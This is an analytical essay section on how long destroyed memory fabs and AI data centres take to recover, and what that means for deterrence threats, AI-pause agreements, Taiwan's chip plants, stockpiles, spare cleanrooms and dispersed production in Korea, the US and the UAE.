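A destroyed industry may recover much sooner than an attacker expects. The bombing of Germany in the Second World War is a well-documented test of this. The *Over-all Report (European War)* (1945) presents the findings of the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a government study with a planned staff of about 1,250.

German industry recovered faster than Allied planners had expected. After American raids on the ball-bearing plants at Schweinfurt in 1943, Germany spread production over more sites, drew on stocks and redesigned some equipment to use fewer bearings. Aircraft output rose during 1944 despite heavy raids on aircraft factories that February. Many machine tools survived even when the buildings burnt or collapsed, so workers could dig them out and use them again.

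Attacks on synthetic fuel plants had a more lasting effect, partly because the bombers came back as crews repaired the damage. Output collapsed, and Germany had few substitutes for the fuel. The damage from a single raid was therefore a poor guide to the effect of a long campaign.

Fabs would probably recover more slowly than German factories did in the Second World War. A lathe can survive under rubble, but smoke alone damaged many tools at SK Hynix's Wuxi fab in 2013, and an ordinary workshop can't make a replacement for an EUV scanner. Germany also had spare factory capacity early in the war, while today's memory plants run almost full.

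People have underestimated how long fabs take to recover. Early forecasts for Samsung's Austin plant and for UICC were far too short. But those forecasters had no reason to exaggerate the damage, while a government that wants its threat to work may prefer the longest estimate it can find.

Ten years is too long an estimate for a memory company that loses one fab but keeps its engineers and other sites. It would probably have a qualified product after about three years and its former output back after about four. The German case suggests that an attacker who is right about the rebuilding time could still overestimate how long the shortage will last, because customers may find substitutes sooner. Memory makers can switch a working line to another product in months, so a shortage of HBM could ease well before the destroyed fabs reopen.

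### The cost of carrying out the threat

Slow recovery makes an attack on fabs more damaging, but it can also make the threat less believable, because the attacker and its allies may need the same chips.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* discusses a plan by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China would pause software progress from about 2030 but keep adding hardware. Total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033. Each country would put its data centres where the other could destroy them in response to a violation of the agreement.

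Forethought argues that destroying a country's data centres wouldn't eliminate its AI capacity for long, because its fabs could quickly supply chips for new data centres. An attacker would have to destroy the fabs as well. By then, billions of robots might be able to build more fabs, so the attacker would also have to destroy the robots. Carrying out the threat would destroy most of the physical economy, so governments would face enormous pressure not to do it.

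China might also gain little by punishing an American breach. The Americans might already have copied their best AI models to safety, and China would expect to lose its own data centres in response. If its leaders hesitated for even a few days, AI systems might advance so far that an attack came too late. Forethought suggests leaving the decision to highly reliable AI systems, but governments might find that harder to accept than the original threat.

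This plan is set in the 2030s, and its robots may make recovery faster than it is today. They could build a cleanroom sooner and install more tools at once, and AI systems might find the causes of bad chips with fewer test runs. Some delays would be harder to remove, since a DRAM wafer now spends three to four months in the fab even when every tool works. Still, estimates based on present construction records will probably be too long for a threat ten years from now.

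### Destroying Taiwan's fabs to deter an invasion

The longest-running debate about destroying chip plants concerns those in Taiwan. They mainly make logic chips, but the arguments also apply to memory-chip plants.

A 2021 article in the US Army War College's quarterly journal argued that the United States and Taiwan should plan to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. China would then gain an island that was expensive to hold and had lost its most valuable industry. Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, later defended the idea, comparing it with Britain's decision to sink French warships after France surrendered to Nazi Germany.

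The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that China wanted Taiwan long before the island made chips, and would want it just as much if it were poor and agricultural. A government prepared to accept the consequences of an invasion would be unlikely to call it off because some factories would be destroyed.

The Council also thinks the threat harms Taiwan's morale. Chinese officials and state media have used talk of an American "plan for the destruction of Taiwan" to present the United States as an unreliable friend. If the Taiwanese came to believe this, they might be less willing to resist an invasion.

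Yadav and Reason, writing for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, also question whether the threat is credible. Taiwan would be threatening to ruin its own economy, and if the United States encouraged it to do so, Taiwan might infer that American forces weren't coming. Once the fabs were gone, the United States would also have one less practical reason to help retake the island.

The Council's last objection is that destruction is unnecessary. TSMC's fabs depend on tools, parts and technical support from the United States and its allies, so those governments could make the fabs useless to China by withholding these. Fujian Jinhua's long delay after its American suppliers left supports this, but the growth of CXMT and YMTC since 2022 suggests that a working fab can keep running without them for longer than the Council implies. Yadav and Reason also doubt that countries would keep up strict sanctions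 for long, given the cost to their own economies.

A long recovery time strengthens Taiwan's threat to destroy its own fabs because China couldn't quickly rebuild them, especially without EUV scanners. But the delay would also hurt Taiwan and its customers, who buy more of its advanced chips than China can. Taiwan would give up years of income for a threat that might not change Beijing's decision. The Council on Foreign Relations recommends that the United States reduce its dependence on Taiwan's chips by making more chips and training more engineers at home.

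### Dismantling chip production by agreement

Slow recovery could be more useful in a peaceful agreement. In 2026, one AI safety researcher proposed that governments dismantle the supply chain for advanced AI chips, including the chips and the factories that make them. The researcher would prefer to do this through a serious international commitment that lets countries check on each other. Governments could compensate the companies and buy back unaccounted-for chips. The researcher presents this partly as a way to avoid a later panic in which governments bomb data centres.

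If a country then broke the agreement, it would need time to rebuild before it could train powerful AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls this the breakout time, and raises the question of whether countries could lengthen it by verifiably removing data centres, chips or chip production. A country that had given up only its data centres might build and equip new ones in a year or two. If it had also given up its fabs, rebuilding could take three or four years, giving other countries longer to notice and respond. Rebuilding would take even longer if ASML had stopped making EUV scanners.

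MIRI supports earlier limits for a similar reason. Governments would find it much easier to monitor advanced chip fabs and large concentrations of computers than to judge from abroad what an AI system can do. But earlier limits would also deprive the world of some of AI's benefits or delay them.

Recovery might be faster after an orderly closure than after destruction. Companies could keep their buildings and recipes and put their tools in storage, and engineers could move to older product lines. An agreement meant to ensure a long breakout time would need rules for all of these. But if a country waited ten years before breaking the agreement, many engineers would have retired and the old tools might no longer work.

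Closing DRAM fabs would cut the supply of memory for phones and ordinary servers as well as for AI accelerators. Governments could avoid this by closing only the plants that stack DRAM into HBM. But Samsung expects to build and open its new packaging plant in 19 months, so closing only the stacking plants would allow a much faster breakout than closing the DRAM fabs.

An agreement that only stops production achieves less the more accelerators the world has already installed. Forethought therefore leans towards limiting hardware first, because governments can allow more later but would find it very hard to destroy valuable data centres and fabs once they exist. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that if AI systems become able to automate AI research, breakout times could be very short even with limited computing power. Countries might then have to delete their most capable systems too,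 and checking that a rival had done so would be much harder than checking that a fab was closed.

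## Preparing for the loss of memory and computing capacity

Companies and governments can shorten a recovery by preparing for its slowest stages. A company that lost a memory fab could have a qualified product about a year and a half sooner if it already had a finished spare cleanroom. A second site running the same process would help the company restore normal yield. Stocks of finished chips can cover gaps of a few months, but covering a three-year gap in HBM supply would take more chips than anyone could realistically set aside.

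### Stocks of finished memory

A stock doesn't speed up any stage of the rebuild, but it gives customers something to use in the meantime. The amount needed depends on how long the gap lasts and how much of the lost output other producers can replace:

**M = G(1 − r)**

The stock needed is M = G × (1 − r), where M is the size of the stock in months of the lost plants' normal output, G is the length of the gap in months, and r is the share of that output that other producers replace. If the gap lasts three years and other producers replace half, the stock must hold 36 × 0.5 = 18 months of output.

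Growing demand raises that figure. The table shows how many months of output are needed for a three-year gap if demand rises in yearly steps and other producers always meet the same share of it.

| Share others replace | Steady demand | Demand grows 30% a year | Demand doubles each year |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 36 | 48 | 84 |
| 25% | 27 | 36 | 63 |
| 50% | 18 | 24 | 42 |
| 75% | 9 | 12 | 21 |

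Other producers would need time to switch their lines. If they replaced 20 percent of the lost output in the first year, 50 percent in the second and 80 percent in the third, and demand stayed steady, the stock needed to cover the shortfall would still equal 18 months of the lost output. But customers would use more than half of that stock in the first year.

Samsung and SK Hynix earned about $16.3 billion from HBM in the third quarter of 2026, by Bernstein's estimate. Eighteen months of their HBM output would cost about $98 billion at that quarter's prices, and buying on that scale would drive prices up.

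The chips needed for a reserve aren't available. By February 2026 Micron had sold all its HBM3E and HBM4 for the rest of the year and could meet only half to two-thirds of the demand from some key customers, according to the Wall Street Journal article in Mint. If governments took 5 percent of HBM output for a reserve, they would noticeably worsen the shortage and still need 30 years to collect 18 months' supply.

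HBM also becomes outdated quickly. HBM4 followed HBM3E after about two years. *Korea’s ₩800 Trillion Semiconductor Bet*, from the analysts' newsletter SemiVision Research (2026), reports that Samsung was already sending customers samples of the next version, HBM4E, by the end of May 2026.

The owner of a stock can keep it up to date by selling the oldest chips and buying new ones. But if all HBM passed through an 18-month stock, every new accelerator would contain memory that was 18 months old. After a disaster, the last chips to leave the stock would be three years old. The chips would also need processors designed for that kind of HBM, so a government might have to store those too.

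Stockpiling makes more sense for the ordinary DRAM in cars, medical equipment and weapons, because these products often use the same chip for many years. A few months' supply for essential users would be fairly cheap and could cover much of a gap like the one after the 2013 fire at Wuxi. The best time to buy would be during a slump, like the one after the pandemic, when technology companies had warehouses full of unused memory. The government would then have to resist pressure to release its stock during every ordinary shortage.

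Some customers reserve future output instead. SemiVision Research reports that Micron has signed 16 long-term agreements with $22 billion in customer commitments. The terms include cash deposits, minimum prices and payment for chips the buyer doesn't take. These contracts affect who gets the chips but don't directly increase the supply. They may also give buyers little protection if the seller's fab burns down. Four months after the Wuxi fire, one customer with a long-term contract was still waiting for deliveries.

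### Spare cleanrooms and stored tools

A company with a spare cleanroom can replace a lost fab without waiting for construction. The next table uses the earlier estimates for a company that loses one fab but has other sites and can redirect tools it has already ordered. It uses an assumed 20 months for filling the fab in every case.

| Preparation | Qualified product | Former output |
|---|---:|---:|
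| None | 37 months | 48 months |
| Finished spare cleanroom | 19 months | 30 months |
| Spare cleanroom and a full set of stored tools | 13 months | 24 months |

A spare building would cost roughly $3 billion to $10 billion, plus maintenance, based on the earlier estimates of fab costs. An empty frame is cheaper but saves less time, because crews still have to fit out the cleanroom.

The main difficulty is keeping spare cleanrooms empty, because their owners can make a lot of money by filling them during a shortage. A government could pay an owner to wait, but this would hold back memory production while the shortage lasted. A disaster that destroys a factory might also destroy a spare cleanroom on the same campus. And a cleanroom is no use without permission to equip it, as SK Hynix has found in Dalian, where it has had an empty one since 2023.

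Storing a full set of tools looks like poor value. Twenty EUV scanners would cost about €4.8 billion and use up nearly a third of ASML's planned output for 2026. In the table, the stored tools save only six months, because the owner could otherwise redirect tools meant for a new fab. They would save more time for an owner with nothing on order, but toolmakers would release newer models while the tools sat in storage.

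Spare parts are a better investment because they can keep the surviving tools running and help repair damaged ones. They would also help if the disaster hit a toolmaker instead of a fab. *Warfighter Advantage* (Achilleiou, Beltz and colleagues, 2025), a student report from the US National Defense University, warns that any disruption to ASML or its critical suppliers would significantly affect chip production. Parts for older models lose their value when fabs retire the machines, so the owner has to keep updating the stockpile.

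The equivalent for a data centre is a spare transformer, stored far enough from the substation that the same event is unlikely to destroy both. It costs very little compared with a gigawatt campus and could save a wait of two years or more.

### A second site and the people to run it

A second site keeps producing its own share of output after the first is lost. It also gives engineers a working line to copy, which could cut the time needed to restore yield from about two years to seven months. But memory fabs normally run at almost full capacity, so the second site can't make up much of the lost output.

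Samsung is the most exposed of the three leading makers because it produces all its DRAM in South Korea. Dong-Ilbo's *A reality check for chip policy* (2026) reports growing discussion inside the company that this concentration weakened its position in that year's bonus negotiations, since a strike could have been extremely expensive. A second site abroad would therefore have some value even without a war or a fire.

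To serve as a model for rebuilding a destroyed line, a surviving fab needs to run the same process. Micron's fab in Virginia has started making DDR4, an older type of DRAM, with the 1-alpha process. These chips are useful to carmakers and the military, but the fab would be a poor model for rebuilding a line that makes the newest HBM.

The second site may also depend on the first for a later step. TechSpot reports that TSMC made its first wafer of AI chips for Nvidia in Arizona, then had to send it to Taiwan for packaging. A war over Taiwan would have prevented those chips from being finished, even if the American fab was undamaged.

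If a company is expanding anyway, the added cost of using a second site is only the difference between building there and building at home. That difference can still be large if the second site is in a country with high construction costs, such as the United States. A small second fab may also be inefficient to run.

Copying the recipes and maintenance records is much cheaper, and could save a company from rediscovering thousands of tool settings. But each extra copy is another that a rival might steal. South Korea treats chips as a core national technology and wants to keep manufacturing information at home, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korean manufacturers redraw China playbook as U.S. pressure escalates*. That could make it harder for Samsung or SK Hynix to keep a complete copy abroad, where it would be safest from a Korean war.

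Trained staff are harder to duplicate. A professor quoted in The Korea Herald's *Korea's W800tr chip bet depends on moving talent south* says that new engineers have to learn on the production line, alongside experienced staff, because universities can't afford the machines. A company can prepare by moving experienced engineers between its sites every few years. Their original line has to run without them while they are away, and the method fails if most of them still live near the same fab. By the earlier estimate, yield would take four years to recover instead of two if most of the engineers were lost.

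### Licences and delivery priority

An agreement among allies could shorten the wait for tools without anyone paying for idle machines. If South Korea lost most of its memory capacity, such an agreement could bring the last replacement EUV scanner more than two years sooner, provided owners also redirected their existing orders.

The agreement would harm chipmakers elsewhere by delaying their own fabs. Governments would have to decide beforehand how large a loss should trigger the agreement, what share of each toolmaker's output should go to the rebuild, and who should compensate the companies that wait. Even then, a government might break its promise if its own industry were short of tools.

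Current relations between Washington and Seoul show how difficult this could be. UA.News' *South Korea plans to relocate airbase for chip factories*, citing The Japan Times, reports that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said more of South Korea's AI expansion should take place in the United States and has warned of new tariffs.

Emergency export licences would be simpler. The United States could agree now that Samsung and SK Hynix may replace destroyed tools in their Chinese fabs up to the previous capacity. Congress could also state in the MATCH Act that a foreign-owned fab rebuilt after a disaster still counts as an existing one. Washington would lose some control over production in China, particularly if the only tools available were newer than those destroyed. The companies couldn't fully rely on the promise, because the Commerce Department withdrew their earlier exemption in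 2025.

### Micron's American fabs

Micron (2026) announced in July that it would spend more than $250 billion in the United States by 2035, and repeated its long-term goal of making 40 percent of its DRAM there. It is building two fabs in Idaho and plans up to four in New York. The Spokesman-Review's *U.S.’s biggest memory-chip maker, Boise’s Micron, booms as never before* puts the cost of each Idaho fab at $25 billion over two decades, and reports that the first will be the country's first new memory fab in more than 20 years.

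Micron says it is expanding to meet demand for AI memory, and it lists national security among the benefits. It also says it will adjust its supply plans to market conditions, so some of the American fabs could be delayed in a slump. Government grants may make delays less likely. The US government has promised Micron more than $6.1 billion, and the company had to reach construction milestones in Idaho before it could claim some of the money.

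The fabs would give the United States a large domestic supply but would replace only part of a major loss in Asia. Forty percent of Micron's present capacity is about 154,000 wafers a month, less than a fifth of the 800,000 lost in the earlier South Korean example. Micron will have grown by the time it reaches its goal, but demand for memory will have grown too.

Micron also plans to invest up to $3 billion in American suppliers. This could make the fabs less dependent on imported materials, though they would still need scanners from the Netherlands.

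### South Korea's plan for the south-west

On 29 June 2026 the South Korean government announced that Samsung and SK Hynix would spend 800 trillion won (about $517 billion) on four memory fabs in the Gwangju and South Jeolla region. Gwangju is about 266 kilometres from Seoul. The new cluster would make the country less dependent on the fabs around the capital, although North Korean missiles can reach the south-west too.

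Military security was not one of the main reasons given. President Lee Jae Myung did not mention North Korea or the danger of an attack in his speech that day, which 김 and 신 (2026) published in full in *李대통령, '3대 메가프로젝트 보고회' 모두발언*. He spoke about the demand for chips, the supply of land, power and water, and the need for growth outside the capital. His chief of staff gave similar reasons at a briefing afterwards, according to 김 (2026) in *'최대 규모' 릴레이 지역 투자*.

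Officials and companies did mention supply risks in more general terms. At a debate in July, a trade ministry official said Taiwan and Japan were spreading out their plants to reduce supply-chain risk, as reported by 권 (2026) in *삼성·SK 800조 호남 반도체*. SK Hynix said more sites could make its supply more stable, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘반도체 다극화’ 실현가능할까* (2026). SBS's *반도체 공장 입지로 나라 두 쪽 날 판* (2026), a commentary published three days before the announcement, made the clearest security argument, which was that South Korea should avoid concentrating its most important assets in one region. It pointed to TSMC's fabs in several Taiwanese cities.

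The plan would only partly reduce the concentration. Samsung and SK Hynix still intend to build ten fabs at Yongin, near Seoul, while the south-west would get four.

Those four may also take a long time to become a useful backup. The government wants the first to begin mass production by 2030, but it expects to clear the chosen site, a military airbase, only by mid-2028. Even if construction began immediately after that, a fab that took 21 to 35 months to reach first output would start producing between spring 2030 and spring 2031.

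Electricity is another problem. One energy economist told the July debate that the new fabs and data centres would raise the region's peak demand from 11.8 to 19.1 gigawatts, while its dependable supply was 14.2. Another speaker thought the region was better suited to data centres, which need much less ultrapure water than fabs.

Staffing may be the hardest part. Korean job-seekers talk of a "southern recruitment limit" at Pyeongtaek, south of which many top engineers don't want to work. The Korea Herald reports that the few thousand specialists who manage chip design and yield have been the most reluctant to move. If they stay near Seoul and only visit the south-western fabs, a war around the capital could leave those fabs intact but short of people who know how to fix them.

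### The UAE's dispersed data centres

The UAE is planning more directly for attack. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that officials are redesigning a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi after Iran's strikes on the Gulf. The UAE will probably build a network of data centres across the country instead of a single 26-square-kilometre site. Officials are considering putting some underground and the most sensitive ones inside mountains. They may also use blast-resistant concrete, air defences, and backup power and cooling.

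These details come from anonymous sources, and Reuters couldn't establish how the changes would affect the project's cost or timing. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was going as planned but that it kept the design under review. The first phase, a one-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion, is expected to go ahead with some extra protection.

Spreading capacity across more sites and strengthening buildings mainly limit the damage. If the five gigawatts were spread evenly over ten sites, destroying one would remove a tenth of the capacity. Backup power and cooling could also shorten the recovery, since one of Amazon's damaged buildings in the UAE lost its cooling even though the strike hit few of its servers.

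Every extra site needs its own grid connection and guards, and a company training one model across several sites needs very fast links between them. Spreading sites across one small country may not protect them enough. According to Amazon's statement in The Times of Israel, the damage in its Bahrain region extended across more than one of the region's separate zones and exceeded what its services were designed to survive. Customers still need backups in another country. A company that loses its servers also needs new accelerators, however well it protects its buildings.

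### The case against spreading production

Duplicating plants can be very expensive. Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* that international specialisation saves the chip industry $45 billion to $125 billion a year. They say it has helped make prices 35 to 65 percent lower than they would be if each region made everything itself. The study comes from Boston Consulting Group and the American chip industry's trade association, whose members benefit from both subsidies and open trade. It also compares specialisation with complete self-sufficiency, which would cost far more than a second site for memory.

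The same study warns that badly designed subsidies could cause oversupply. The risk is particularly high for memory chips, whose prices have repeatedly collapsed after companies expanded at the same time. Governments might then have to keep paying for second sites that their owners wanted to close.

A different objection is that Taiwan and South Korea are protected in part by other countries' dependence on their chips. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *The absurd push to relocate Yongin’s semiconductor plants to Saemangeum* (2026), a professor at Seoul National University calls the chip industry a "silicon shield" against the military threat from North Korea. If the United States could get its chips elsewhere, it might have less reason to defend either country. A large American stockpile could have the same effect while it lasted.

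This objection applies mainly to production that moves abroad. The fabs in south-western Korea would leave the world at least as dependent on South Korea. The Straits Times' *South Korea’s bold new chip cluster tests strategy to stay ahead* describes the plan as a bet on keeping the country indispensable to the AI supply chain.

Even production abroad would reduce the dependence slowly. TechSpot reports that current projects will raise American chip capacity by about half by 2030, but that the United States will still produce only around 10 percent of global output.

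The protection may also be weaker than its supporters think. The United States stations about 28,000 military personnel in South Korea, and the alliance is decades older than the country's lead in memory. China's claim to Taiwan also predates the island's chip industry. The argument is stronger for Taiwan, because no treaty commits the United States to defend the island, and concern about losing its chips could affect the decision to intervene. Taiwan therefore has more reason than South Korea to keep its most advanced production at home, even though this leaves its customers less protected in a war.
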